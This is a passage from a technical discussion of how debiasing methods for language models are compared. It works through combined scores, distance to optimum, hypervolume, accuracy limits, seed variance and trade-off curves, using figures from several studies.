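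The UDDIA experiment leaves the language modelling score, $L$, out of its version of ICAT because it reports fluency separately. Self-Debias scores 86.0 on this version, better than the untreated GPT-2's 81.8, but its $L$ is only 49.2. Including $L$ lowers the scores to roughly 42 for Self-Debias and 56 for GPT-2, and moves Self-Debias from third place to last.

### Weighted sums

A weighted sum lets the user set the price. Raheem uses one to combine the judge's two ratings of a candidate word, each from 0 to 1:

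$$\text{score} = \alpha \cdot \text{fairness} + (1 - \alpha) \cdot \text{fluency}$$

Suppose one word is rated 1.0 for fairness and 0.6 for fluency, and another is rated 0.7 and 0.95. If fairness has weight $\alpha = 0.5$ and fluency has weight $1 - \alpha$, the more fluent word scores higher, 0.825 to 0.80. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.6 puts the fairer word ahead, 0.84 to 0.80.

Both ratings here run from 0 to 1, but bias gaps and perplexity have no common scale, and the choice of scaling can decide the result. The following table combines overall bias and perplexity from the GPT-2 experiment with equal weight, using four ways of scaling them. Min–max scaling sets the best value in the comparison to 0 and the worst to 1.

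| Scaling before averaging | Trigger | UDDIA-b | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.44 | 7.15 | Trigger |
| Divide by GPT-2's value | 0.87 | 0.85 | UDDIA-b |
| Min–max over all five methods | 0.27 | 0.13 | UDDIA-b |
| Min–max over GPT-2, Trigger and UDDIA-b | 0.27 | 0.50 | Trigger |

The scores of Trigger and UDDIA-b on the original measures do not change between the last two rows. The last row only leaves out the poor perplexities of Self-Debias and A-INLP. Without them, the difference between 10.63 and 12.66 grows from a small part of the scale to all of it.

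The choice is clearer when stated as an exchange rate. Going from Trigger to UDDIA-b lowers bias by 0.60 and raises perplexity by 2.03, so UDDIA-b is the better choice for anyone willing to accept more than about 3.4 points of added perplexity for each point of bias removed. Readers can agree or disagree with that rate more easily than with "equal weights".

When scores are averaged, changing the units of one score can reverse the result. In its experiments on toxic language, the UDDIA paper averages perplexity with the percentage of prompts that lead to toxic text. The DExperts method reduces that percentage from 52.0 to 12.8 but raises perplexity from 25.45 to 32.41, so the average improves from 38.7 to 22.6. If the toxicity figures are written as fractions (0.520 and 0.128), the average worsens from 13.0 to 16.3.

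A plain average over benchmarks is also a weighted sum, in which the weight of each kind of benchmark depends on how many of that kind are included. *Self-Debias* (2026), which presents a different training method from the one by Schick and colleagues, reports an average of 81.7 over fairness and reasoning tests, against 77.4 for Qwen2.5. Adding more fairness tests to this average would give fairness more weight, even if nobody had decided that it matters more.

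A weighted average can also rule out a balanced method, whatever the weights. Suppose three methods have the scores (0, 10), (10, 0) and (6, 6) on two measures where lower is better. No method dominates another, and many users would want the balanced one. But its weighted average is always 6, while the better of the two extreme methods always gets 5 or less.

### Average rank

Ranking the methods on each measure and averaging the ranks removes the problem of units, but it makes a method's result depend on which other methods are compared. When GPT-2, Trigger and UDDIA-b are ranked on the four measures, Trigger leads with an average rank of 2.00 to UDDIA-b's 2.25. Replacing GPT-2 with A-INLP puts UDDIA-b ahead, 1.75 to 2.00, even though the scores of Trigger and UDDIA-b are the same as before.

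Ranking also discards the size of each difference. GPT-2 takes 1.34 seconds for 100 tokens and Self-Debias takes 1.35, a difference no user would notice, yet Self-Debias ranks a full place lower. Trigger takes twice as long as GPT-2 but ranks only three places below Self-Debias. When all five methods are ranked, the untreated GPT-2 has the best average rank, 2.25, because time and memory make up half of the measures and it ranks first on both by doing no debiasing.

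### Distance to the optimum

The distance to optimum (DTO) measures how far a model is from a point where every score is perfect. If accuracy $a$ and fairness $f$ both run from 0 to 1, the normalised form is

$$\text{DTO} = \sqrt{\frac{(1-a)^2 + (1-f)^2}{2}}$$

so that 0 is perfect and 1 is the greatest possible distance. As Han and colleagues point out, a method that dominates another always has a smaller DTO, and the method with the smallest DTO is always on the Pareto front. Unlike a weighted sum, DTO can select a compromise. In the example with three methods, if (0, 0) is the ideal, the balanced one is 8.5 away and the others are 10 away.

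Proskurina, Metzler and colleagues (2026), in *Debias-SparseGPT*, apply DTO to models that they shrink by pruning (setting some of the weights to zero) while trying to limit bias. They measure accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and fairness as the percentage of "not stated" answers on UnQover, whose questions resemble BBQ's ambiguous ones.

The original Llama-3.1-8B scores 63.17 on MMLU and 30.10 on UnQover, which puts it 36.83 and 69.90 points short of perfect:

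$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3683^2 + 0.6990^2}{2}} = 0.559$$

After pruning with debiasing, the scores are 59.76 and 60.46, and the DTO falls to

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4024^2 + 0.3954^2}{2}} = 0.399$$

This is a large improvement when fairness is measured with UnQover. But the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 6.99 to 8.19, which DTO doesn't reflect because neither benchmark measures it. And when fairness is measured with BBQ instead, pruning lowers the score from 76.40 to 70.70 and raises the DTO from 0.309 to 0.352, so the original model is better.

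Squaring the shortfalls makes the larger one count for more. For the original model, a small gain on UnQover reduces the DTO 1.9 times as much as an equal gain on MMLU. For the pruned model, the two gains count about equally. DTO therefore gives performance and fairness relative weights that change with the model's shortfalls, although Han and colleagues describe it as suited to users who have no preference between the two.

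The choice of optimum can also change which result ranks higher. Han and colleagues tested methods on a classifier that reads biographies and predicts which of 28 professions a person has. They measured fairness by how evenly the classifier recognised professions across groups defined by gender and economic status. One method, adversarial training, had an accuracy of 79.1% and a fairness of 64.5% at one setting, and 68.8% and 72.1% at another. If the optimum is 100% on both measures, the more accurate setting is slightly closer to it, at 41.2 percentage points against 41.9. But the classifier reached only about 82% accuracy without debiasing, so one could reasonably set the optimum at that accuracy and keep fairness at 100%. The distances are then 35.6 and 30.9, which puts the fairer setting clearly closer.

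*Fair-GPTQ* (2025) extends DTO to a Three-Target Optimum by adding time per token as a third measure. It converts time to an efficiency score from 0 for the slowest model to 1 for the fastest, so the result again depends on which other models are compared. In the GPT-2 experiment, UDDIA-b would get an efficiency of 0.84. If Trigger were removed from the comparison, A-INLP would become the slowest method and UDDIA-b's efficiency would fall to 0.50, even though its speed hadn't changed.

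### Hypervolume

Hypervolume comes from the study of optimisation with several goals. One picks a reference point with poor values on every measure and calculates the area between it and a method's scores. With two measures where lower is better, a method with bias $b$ and perplexity $p$ dominates a rectangle of area

$$(r_b - b)(r_p - p)$$

up to the reference point $(r_b, r_p)$. With three measures the area becomes a volume.

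If the reference point is a bias of 3 and a perplexity of 20, UDDIA-b scores $1.36 \times 7.34 = 9.98$ and Trigger scores $0.76 \times 9.37 = 7.12$. If the reference perplexity is 13 instead, UDDIA-b scores $1.36 \times 0.34 = 0.46$ and Trigger scores $0.76 \times 2.37 = 1.80$. UDDIA-b scores higher when the reference perplexity is above about 15.2, and Trigger scores higher below that. A low reference perplexity makes UDDIA-b's rectangle so short that its area is small however little bias it has.

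Methods beyond the reference point score zero. With a reference perplexity of 13, this happens to both Self-Debias and A-INLP, so the measure cannot be used to rank them against each other. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) warns that this happens easily when methods differ a lot in quality. It sets the reference point from the results of a random search, so that the point does not depend on the methods being compared.

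*Variable Search Stepsize for Randomized Local Search in Multi-Objective Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) gives a more specific rule. It places the reference point beyond the worst value on each measure, by a tenth of the range between best and worst. That paper, too, takes the range from a random search, which has no obvious equivalent in debiasing research. Taking the range from the methods themselves does not work well. If the rule is applied to Trigger and UDDIA-b alone, they tie, as would any two methods of which neither dominates the other, because each rectangle is 1.1 times the range on one measure and 0.1 times the range on the other. With the range of all five methods, UDDIA-b wins by 8.37 to 5.64, again because of the poor perplexities of two methods that nobody would choose on these measures.

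Hypervolume is more useful for judging a set of options. With the reference point at (3, 20), Trigger and UDDIA-b together dominate an area of 11.53, which is 1.54 more than UDDIA-b alone. Hypervolume can also be used to judge one method at many strength settings, and it is closely related to the area under a trade-off curve.

### Setting limits

The alternative is to set limits on all but one of the measures and choose the method that does best on the remaining one. For example, a user might set minimum standards for text quality and speed, then choose the method with the least bias among those that meet them. In the GPT-2 experiment, this gives a definite answer that varies with the user's requirements.

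| Highest acceptable perplexity | Longest acceptable time per 100 tokens | Least biased option |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.6 seconds | UDDIA-b (1.64) |
| 12 | 3.0 seconds | Trigger (2.24) |
| 20 | 1.4 seconds | Self-Debias (2.21) |
| 12 | 1.6 seconds | GPT-2 without debiasing (2.77) |

A-INLP wins only when memory is limited. If the only limit is 2.1 GiB of memory, it is the only debiasing method that meets it. Every undominated method wins under some set of limits, because the limits can be set to that method's own scores. Using limits can therefore lead to balanced compromises that weighted sums would not select.

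As the last row of the table shows, another advantage of limits is that evaluators can conclude that no debiasing method is good enough yet for a particular use. A ranking always has a winner, even if all of the methods are unacceptable.

The weakness of a fixed limit is that a small difference near it can decide the verdict. If perplexity may rise by at most 10% over the base model, UDDIA-b passes on the diverse prompts, where the increase is 9%, and fails on the simple ones, where it is 14%. The level of the limit matters too. In the biography experiment, Han and colleagues looked for the fairest setting of each method within a maximum loss of accuracy. On the data used for choosing settings, ordinary adversarial training was the fairest when the limit was 5 percentage points, with a fairness score of 58.7%. When the limit was 10 points, it stayed at 58.7%, while two later variants of it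 reached 64.2%. So it helps to compare methods under several limits, and to fix the main one before seeing the results. Otherwise a team can choose a limit that its own method just meets.

### Are single scores worth having?

A single score gives a computer something to maximise when it searches through hundreds of settings. If a team fixes the formula in advance, it also can't as easily stress whichever measure came out well, and the score can expose a method like FairFil that gains fairness by ruining the text. Anyone who picks a method is already trading the measures against each other, and a formula makes that trade-off explicit.

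But most of the formulas in use set that trade-off by accident. The weight given to bias depends on the form of the ICAT formula, the units of perplexity or the presence of a weak method in the comparison, and no one has argued that it is the right weight. A single weight is unlikely to suit everyone. A company that screens job applications may accept clumsier sentences for a small reduction in bias, while a phone app may be unable to use any method that needs extra memory.

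Limits seem better than single scores for choosing between methods, because a user can judge whether a delay of 0.2 seconds or a 10% rise in perplexity is acceptable, but would find it much harder to judge what a DTO of 0.399 means. Single scores are easier to defend for tuning one method, where the alternatives and the units stay the same. In either case, the separate scores should appear alongside the combined one, so that readers who value fluency or speed differently can redo the calculation.

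## Comparisons that test each method at one setting

Most debiasing papers test each method at one setting and list the scores in a table. This takes little enough compute to cover many methods, models and benchmarks. But each row shows a method with only one set of training choices, and the method might have ranked differently with another.

### An early survey with two opposite rankings

Later papers have reused the tests and numbers from the survey by Meade and colleagues. The team applied CDA (counterfactual data augmentation), INLP, SentenceDebias, Schick and colleagues' Self-Debias, and Dropout to GPT-2 and to BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa, three older models that fill in blanks in a sentence. Dropout continues a model's training while randomly switching off more of its internal activity than usual, which may keep it from learning unwanted associations.

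The team measured bias with StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and SEAT. SEAT tests whether a model's vectors for one group lie closer to certain concepts, such as family or career, than its vectors for another group do. It detected no statistically significant gender bias in the untreated GPT-2, so it could not show whether debiasing helped that model. The team measured text quality by perplexity on part of WikiText-2.

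The table gives the results for GPT-2 and gender. The last column applies the ICAT formula to the stereotype and language modelling scores.

| | Stereotype score | Perplexity | Language modelling score | ICAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 62.65 | 30.2 | 91.01 | 68.0 |
| with CDA | 64.02 | 35.3 | 90.36 | 65.0 |
| with Dropout | 63.35 | 37.4 | 90.40 | 66.3 |
| with Self-Debias | 60.84 | 31.9 | 89.07 | 69.8 |
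| with INLP | 60.17 | 42.5 | 91.62 | 73.0 |
| with SentenceDebias | 56.05 | 65.5 | 87.43 | 76.9 |

CDA and Dropout made GPT-2 worse on every measure. The other three methods reduced bias, but among them a better ICAT score always came with worse perplexity. SentenceDebias had the best ICAT score and the worst perplexity, more than twice that of the untreated model.

The reversal happens because the language modelling score is easy to keep high. A model only has to give a sensible ending a higher probability than an unrelated one, and it can do that even if it has become much worse at predicting ordinary text. SentenceDebias lowered this score by only 4% while raising ICAT's bias factor by 18%. INLP raised the score slightly, although it also raised perplexity by 41%.

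Meade and colleagues report a strong negative correlation between perplexity and the language modelling score. Among the six versions of GPT-2 in the table, the correlation is −0.68, but it is +0.55 when SentenceDebias is excluded.

These ICAT values also combine language modelling scores from all of StereoSet's test items, including those on race, religion and professions, with stereotype scores from the gender items alone. This mismatch probably does not explain the reversal, because SentenceDebias would fall below Self-Debias only if its language modelling score on the gender items were under 79.4, which is eight points lower than its score on all items.

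Perplexity is the more believable of the two measures here. Evening out only the gendered words should barely raise it, so a doubling suggests that SentenceDebias also changed many words unrelated to gender.

The survey's other quality check, GLUE, did not show this damage. GLUE is a set of nine language-understanding tasks, and the team trained each model on a task before testing it. GPT-2 with SentenceDebias averaged 72.6, against 73.0 for the untreated model. Meade and colleagues suspect that this extra training lets a model relearn what debiasing removed. If so, GLUE is a poor guide to models used without further training, such as chatbots. A single task can also move the average. INLP lowered BERT's average by one point, but only because BERT's score on one task, WNLI, fell by 10.8 points, while it gained slightly on the other eight.

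The survey concluded that Self-Debias was the strongest method because it lowered the stereotype scores of BERT and GPT-2 for gender, race and religion with little harm to language modelling. The harm was small for GPT-2, but BERT's pseudo-perplexity, the version of perplexity used for models that fill in blanks, rose by 23%. The other methods were less consistent across types of bias. INLP lowered BERT's CrowS-Pairs score for gender from 57.3 to 51.2, but raised its score for race from 62.3 to 68.0.

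### Training a small part of the model

Xie and Lukasiewicz (2023) used much the same tests in *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models* to examine whether CDA still works when training leaves the original weights unchanged. They tried three methods: adapter tuning, which inserts small trainable layers into the network; prefix tuning, which adds trainable vectors to every layer; and prompt tuning, which adds them only to the input.

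| GPT-2, gender | Stereotype score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 62.65 | 29.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 61.88 | 81.8 |
| Adapter tuning | 60.33 | 35.3 |
| Prefix tuning | 61.35 | 31.4 |
| Prompt tuning | 61.30 | 30.6 |

All three dominate full fine-tuning on these two measures, although each trains less than 0.3% as many parameters. They also trained in about five hours instead of seven. One explanation Xie and Lukasiewicz offer is that full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, tends to fit the training text too closely.

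The advantage did not extend to religion, where prompt tuning raised BERT's CrowS-Pairs score from 62.9 to 83.1, a much stronger preference for stereotypes. Xie and Lukasiewicz partly blame the lists of words that CDA swaps, which are shorter for religion and race than for gender and contain more ambiguous words.

The treated models also differed in how much factual knowledge they could recall. On one test, untreated BERT had the right answer among its top ten guesses for 28.7% of questions. After gender debiasing, this fell to between 21% and 23%, whichever part of the model the training changed. GPT-2 started at 10.9% and improved with every kind of training except prompt tuning. The improvement may be due to the training text, which came from Wikipedia.

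### What small models lose

*Paying Alignment Tax with Contrastive Learning* (Korkmaz, Nair and colleagues, 2025) examines such losses of ability. The researchers applied the survey's methods and a few others to GPT-2, Phi-2 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, in increasing order of size. They report that scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell in 76% of evaluations for GPT-2, 67% for Phi-2 and 57% for Llama-2, and they conclude that small models are affected most.

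Their detailed scores for seven subjects, from business to psychology, support this only in part. In these subjects the shares are 57%, 86% and 54%, so Phi-2 did worst, and Llama-2 lost points about as often as it gained them. GPT-2's scores had little room to fall, since they were between 8% and 13% before debiasing, about what guessing gives on questions with up to ten options. The clearest loss was in Phi-2's psychology score, which CDA for gender lowered from 44.0% to 38.9%.

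The study's results for truthfulness depend on the measure. After SentenceDebias for gender, the word overlap between GPT-2's answers and reference answers written by people fell from 0.42 to 0.04. But an AI judge's truthfulness score rose from 35.4 to 56.8, possibly because a vague or garbled answer contains few false claims. With CDA for race, Llama-2's overlap rose from 0.29 to 0.52, while its truthfulness score fell from 80.4 to 39.5.

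Korkmaz and colleagues measured toxicity rather than stereotypes, so their results cannot show how much a model's bias fell in return for its losses.

### Comparisons of chat models

Newer comparisons mostly test chat models' answers. In *BiasFreeBench*, Xu and colleagues compared four prompting methods with four training methods on seven models, including Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o-mini. On questions from BBQ, prompting methods scored higher on average than training methods on all six models tested with both, by 11 to 36 percentage points. Individual methods sometimes departed from this pattern. On an early DeepSeek chat model, for example, a training method called task vector did best of all eight, with a Bias-Free Score of 93.9%.

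The test may favour prompting. Xu and colleagues used only BBQ's ambiguous questions and told the model to choose one of two named people. A model that chose at random would get a Bias-Free Score of 50%, and six of the seven untreated models scored between 44% and 54%. A model that always replied "I cannot tell" would get 100%. A high score therefore depends partly on whether the model ignores the instruction to choose, and a prompt that warns about bias encourages it to do so.

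The ranking also changed on the other benchmark, FairMT-Bench, which scores the last reply in a five-turn conversation. On Llama-3.1-8B, Self-Help, in which the model first rewrites the question, had the best BBQ score (95.5%) but raised the FairMT-Bench score by only two points. Self-Awareness, the short warning about bias, had no effect on the BBQ score but raised the FairMT-Bench score from 76.8% to 89.2%.

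The broadest recent comparison is *Debias It Yourself*, from September 2026. Raj and colleagues tested their psychological interventions and eleven rival methods on three models, with 8, 27 and 70 billion parameters. They used five bias benchmarks: CrowS-Pairs, StereoSet, BBQ, WinoBias and WinoGender. The last two test whether a model links pronouns to occupations by stereotype. For each benchmark, they calculated how far the model's score was from that of an unbiased model. The table averages these distances over the five benchmarks, using the versions without a worked example in the prompt.

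| Mean bias (lower is better) | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-27B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 15.1 | 7.8 | 10.3 |
| Training only | 14.5 | 7.1 | 11.0 |
| Revision only | 7.7 | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| Training and revision | 6.3 | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| Best of the eleven rivals | 10.6 | 2.7 | 6.5 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from revision, in which the model answers, reads instructions for one of the interventions and then answers again. This takes about twice as long per answer. Training alone barely helped, and it made the average slightly worse on the largest model. The choice among the five interventions, such as imagining a person who contradicts the stereotype or taking that person's perspective, made little difference. The lead over the best competing method was large on the smallest model, but on Qwen the combination of training and revision performed almost the same as the best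 competing method.

The team measured general ability with three multiple-choice tests of everyday reasoning and school science. Models using revision were nearly as accurate as untreated models, with about 90% accuracy on Qwen. Two other methods, DebiasLLMs and BiasEdit, sometimes reached similarly low bias, but with much lower accuracy.

These tests do not measure fluency, and a small free-text experiment suggests that this matters. Raj and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B complete 50 prompts from HONEST, a benchmark of hurtful sentence completions, and used GPT-5.5 to grade the results. Combining training and revision, which gave the lowest bias in the table for this model, cut the average harm score from 0.96 to 0.10 out of 6. But the score for refusing or deflecting rose from 0.10 to 1.94 out of 2, so the model avoided harm mostly by declining to complete the text. With revision alone, the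 model refused much less (0.34), but the harm score fell only to 0.76.

In a larger test with 6,000 continuations, revision alone hardly changed the overall share that the Regard classifier rated negative (from 10.7% to 10.3%), because two opposite changes nearly cancelled out. The share fell from 20.9% to 13.1% for prompts about how others regard a person, but rose from 0.5% to 7.5% for prompts about occupations.

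It is also unclear how much revision's success depends on how the instructions are worded. In *Self-Debias*, the 2026 paper on a training method, Llama-3.1-8B without that training lost 9.5 points on average when prompted to correct its own answers. The paper used different benchmarks, but its result shows that a second attempt can make answers worse.

### Unequal tuning effort

Two teams can get very different results from the same method. In the survey by Meade and colleagues, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 35.3 after CDA for gender. Xie and Lukasiewicz started from the same model, with a perplexity of about 30, but got 81.8 after full fine-tuning with CDA. Meade and colleagues trained for 2,000 steps on a tenth of Wikipedia, while Xie and Lukasiewicz made two passes over a fifth of their augmented version. The difference in perplexity between these two runs is larger than the difference between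 the best and worst of the survey's five methods.

A team that introduces a new method has more reason to find good settings for it than for rival methods. Raj and colleagues limited this problem by fixing their own settings in advance and doing no large search. But they tested nine versions of their approach and only one of each rival, and the best of nine will tend to look good partly by luck. They also kept the settings from each rival's original paper, even though those settings were chosen for other models and sometimes for other aims. Their version of DPO, for example, comes from a paper on "source bias", the tendency of search systems to favour text written by AI, which is not a social bias.

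Some competing methods appear to have broken down when tested at one setting. With DebiasNLG, Llama-3.1-8B preferred the anti-stereotypical sentence on 91% of CrowS-Pairs items. On BBQ's ambiguous questions, both Llama models had a bias score of exactly 10.977 with this method. Models of such different sizes are unlikely to match to three decimal places unless both were giving the same fixed pattern of answers. These scores may reflect the settings more than what DebiasNLG can do.

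Other papers seem to copy the scores for competing methods instead of running those methods again. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a fine-tuning method called HEIMAT and compares it with the survey's five methods on BERT. Of its 20 scores for those five methods, 18 match the survey's to two decimal places. One of the other two, INLP's StereoSet gender score, looks like a typing error. It is 67.25 instead of 57.25, which turns a three-point improvement into a seven-point deterioration. The paper also gives untreated BERT a CrowS-Pairs race score of 58.12, while the survey gives 62.33. With this lower starting score, CDA appears to improve the result by 1.4 points instead of 5.6.

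### Methods that train on the test

A method can also gain an advantage if its training data resemble the test. Three of the training methods in *BiasFreeBench* learn from StereoSet, so a good StereoSet score could mean only that they had learned its format and stereotypes. *BiasFreeBench* avoids this problem by testing on other benchmarks. This makes the test harder for the trained methods, which have to apply what they learned to a new kind of question, than for the prompting methods, which receive instructions with each question.

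Overlap can also affect measures of quality. In the survey, CDA lowered BERT's pseudo-perplexity from 4.47 to 4.10, and Dropout lowered it to 4.20. Both methods gave BERT extra training on Wikipedia, and the test text, WikiText-2, also comes from Wikipedia. Meade and colleagues suggest that this training explains the improvement, in which case removing bias did not cause it.

A similar problem affects the method that Korkmaz and colleagues propose, which uses Reddit posts and summaries to train a model to tell good summaries from toxic or inaccurate ones. When Llama-2 summarised Reddit posts, the method raised its score for faithfulness to the original post from 0.040 to 0.325 and slightly reduced toxicity. The paper describes no comparable training on summaries for the other methods, so much of this gain may come from training on the task. One of the other methods, which only instructs the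 model to avoid bias, also improved both scores, and its toxicity was slightly lower than the proposed method's (0.065 against 0.068).

### Small test sets and varying runs

CrowS-Pairs has only 105 items on religion, so each item is worth almost a full percentage point. Untreated BERT preferred the stereotyped sentence on 66 of them, a stereotype score of 62.9. If the items are a random sample of possible items, the usual 95% confidence interval for a share $\hat p$ of $n$ items is

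$$\hat p \pm 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{\hat p (1 - \hat p)}{n}} = 0.629 \pm 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{0.629 \times 0.371}{105}} = 0.629 \pm 0.092$$

The untreated model's interval runs from 53.6 to 72.1. With Self-Debias, BERT preferred the stereotype on 59 items, a score of 56.2 with an interval from 46.7 to 65.7. This interval includes both the ideal score of 50 and the untreated model's score. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because several items may concern the same religion or stereotype.

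Overlapping intervals do not prove that a method had no effect. Both versions of BERT answered the same 105 items, so the evidence for an effect depends on how many answers changed in each direction. If Self-Debias moved seven items away from the stereotype and none towards it, a method with no real effect would move all seven the same way only 1.6% of the time. If it moved 17 items away and ten towards, the net change would still be seven, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 25% of the time. The published scores are the same in both cases, so readers need the answers to individual items to tell them apart.

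The margin of error shrinks slowly as a test set grows. CrowS-Pairs has 262 items on gender, which gives a margin of about six points either way, and 516 on race, which gives about four. A margin of two points would require about 2,400 items. By this standard, the difference of 0.67 between INLP and Self-Debias in the survey's StereoSet results for GPT-2 is far too small to rank them.

Raj and colleagues deal with this better than most. They resample the test items 5,000 times and compare each treated model with the untreated one on the same items, reporting six such comparisons for each of the three models. For revision alone, the interval lies entirely on the side of less bias in 13 of the 18 comparisons and entirely on the side of more bias in one, which uses BBQ questions whose text contains the answer. The other four are inconclusive. Revision therefore very probably reduces measured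 bias on most of these benchmarks. But the intervals compare it only with the untreated model, so we can't tell from them whether its lead over the best rival is real.

Resampling the items also does not capture the variation between training runs, and a single run cannot show how large that variation is. Xie and Lukasiewicz trained each model five times with different random seeds. For BERT with adapter tuning, the CrowS-Pairs score on race averaged 57.2 with a standard deviation of 4.2, so one run might easily have given 53 and another 61. For GPT-2 with prompt tuning against religious bias, perplexity averaged 43.2 with a standard deviation of 17.8. Other combinations were much steadier. When Meade and colleagues repeated CDA for gender on GPT-2 three times, the StereoSet score varied by only about 0.3.

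## Sweeps that compare whole trade-off curves

Most debiasing methods have a setting that controls their strength, such as $\lambda$ in Self-Debias or the number of projections in INLP. A table that reports each method at only one setting may therefore compare a mild version of one method with a strong version of another. A sweep avoids this by testing each method at many strengths, and each method's best results form a trade-off curve.

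### Drawing a curve

The evaluator identifies the setting that controls each method's strength and holds everything else constant, including the prompts and the decoding rule. They then run the method at a range of strengths, where zero is the base model, and measure bias and quality on validation data. They drop any setting if another is at least as good on both measures and better on one. They then measure the remaining settings on separate test data and plot the results. If they chose and scored the settings on the same data, some points on the curve would look better than they are because of chance.

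Schick and colleagues published results for enough settings of Self-Debias on GPT2-XL to show the typical shape of the trade-off curve. Their 2021 experiment is now old, and it concerned toxic language rather than stereotypes. The second column gives the share of continuations with an unwanted attribute, averaged over six attributes such as threats and profanity.

| Strength $\lambda$ | Unwanted text (%) | Perplexity | Perplexity added per point removed |
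|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 39.4 | 17.5 | |
| 10 | 28.8 | 17.6 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 20.8 | 19.2 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 17.6 | 21.4 | 0.69 |

The first ten points involve almost no trade-off, but the last three involve a large one. A table with only the last row would give an average of 0.18 per point, which hides this difference.

The curve also helps to judge other methods. When the team trained GPT2-XL further on 10,000 harmless documents, the share fell to 32.8% and perplexity rose to 18.8. Self-Debias at $\lambda = 10$ does better on both measures.

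RoBERTa shows the same pattern on stereotypes. At $\lambda = 50$, the strength used for the main results, Self-Debias lowered its CrowS-Pairs score from 65.5 to 58.8 and raised its pseudo-perplexity from 8.6 to 9.7. At $\lambda = 10$, the score was 61.7 and the pseudo-perplexity 8.8, which is more than half of the reduction in score with less than a fifth of the increase in pseudo-perplexity.

One method is better than another overall if its curve is better at every level. If the curves cross, neither is better overall, and the evaluator should report the range over which each method leads.

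### Four methods under seven selection rules

Many papers run a sweep and then report only one point from it. Han and colleagues used their biography classifier to test how much the choice of that point matters. For this classifier, fairness means recognising professions equally well in every group.

They compared INLP with three forms of adversarial training. In ordinary adversarial training (ADV), a second network is trained to predict a person's group from the classifier's internal vectors, and the classifier is trained to make those predictions fail. The strength setting is the weight on this part of the classifier's training. DADV uses several adversaries that differ from one another, and A-ADV is a later variant aimed at equal recognition rates.

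For each method, the team used each of seven rules to choose a setting on development data. It then scored every chosen setting by its distance to 100% accuracy and 100% fairness on the test data (DTO, here in percentage points).

| Rule for choosing the setting | INLP | ADV | DADV | A-ADV | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest DTO | 41.9 | 39.0 | 37.9 | 36.9 | A-ADV |
| Highest accuracy | 41.9 | 44.6 | 44.7 | 45.4 | INLP |
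| Highest accuracy with fairness up at least 5 points | 52.6 | 43.3 | 41.0 | 39.5 | A-ADV |
| Highest accuracy with fairness up at least 10 points | 52.6 | 41.8 | 40.5 | 39.0 | A-ADV |
| Highest fairness | 70.2 | 49.4 | 39.9 | 62.1 | DADV |
| Highest fairness with accuracy down at most 5 points | 41.9 | 41.2 | 40.4 | 43.8 | DADV |
| Highest fairness with accuracy down at most 10 points | 41.9 | 41.2 | 41.9 | 42.8 | ADV |

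Each of the four methods ranks first under at least one rule, so a team could make any of them look best by choosing that rule, without changing any measurements.

Some of the wins are weak evidence about the methods. INLP wins under the rule that ignores fairness because its most accurate setting happens to be three or four points fairer than its rivals' most accurate settings. ADV wins under the last rule because that rule selected settings for ADV's two variants that lose another four or five points of accuracy and gain at most 2.5 points of fairness.

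Selecting for fairness alone leads to an INLP setting with perfect fairness on the test data but an accuracy of 29.8%. Professors make up 29.9% of the training biographies, so this classifier had apparently learned to label everyone a professor, which treats all groups alike but makes the classifier useless.

The curves of DADV and A-ADV explain much of the disagreement. With linear interpolation between their published settings, A-ADV is more accurate at fairness levels between about 70% and 80%, by at most 1.4 points. DADV is more accurate by nearly five points at 65% fairness and by more than seven at 89%. The three rules under which A-ADV wins all pick a setting in the range where it leads. A-ADV is therefore the better choice at a required fairness of 75%, and DADV at 89%.

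Those ranges are rough, because the fairness of A-ADV's best setting varied between runs with a standard deviation of 7.7 points. Some groups are also tiny. About 1% of the 221 rappers in the training data, or two or three people, are women from less wealthy countries.

### The area under the curve

Han and colleagues measure the area under the whole performance–fairness curve instead of choosing a single setting. A method with a larger area reaches higher accuracy at a given fairness, on average over the curve. As percentages of a square whose sides run from 0 to 100%, the areas are 44.5 for DADV, 44.0 for A-ADV, 43.6 for ADV and 39.8 for INLP. A square of one percentage point on each side has an area of only 0.01 on this scale, so a difference of 0.5 is not as small as it looks.

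Comparing the areas under the curves doesn't show where the curves cross. DADV ranks first by area, although A-ADV has the single best setting by DTO and leads in the middle range, where many users would want to operate.

The area also includes much that debiasing did not contribute. The published areas match a calculation that counts only accuracy above 29.8%, the score from always answering "professor". On that basis, the untreated classifier that DADV started with, at about 82% accuracy and 58% fairness, already covers an area of about 30, which is more than two thirds of DADV's area.

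The partial area leaves out parts of the curve that nobody would use. Han and colleagues give examples that count only settings above a minimum accuracy, above a minimum fairness or within a maximum DTO. The limit can change the ranking of the methods again. Above 70% accuracy, joining the published settings with straight lines gives an area of 7.4 for A-ADV and 7.5 for ADV, so A-ADV ranks below the method it was meant to improve. The evaluator should therefore fix this limit beforehand, like any other.

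### Curves for models that users cannot modify

Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, used an area of this kind for commercial models whose weights are secret. For a task such as predicting whether someone earns over $50,000, they asked the model about the person's income and group and recorded the probabilities of its answers. They then trained a small classifier to make fair decisions from those probabilities. They varied how strictly the classifier had to be fair, ran every configuration with five random seeds, used validation data to select the undominated settings and calculated the area on test data.

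The horizontal axis of their curve is the fairness violation $u$, the largest difference between groups in, for instance, the rate of positive decisions. Let $T(u)$ be the best accuracy available at violation $u$, and $b$ the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. A plain area extends the curve to the right, so a method with high accuracy goes on collecting area at levels of unfairness that nobody would accept. Xian and colleagues therefore stop at a cutoff $v$ and give more weight to low violations:

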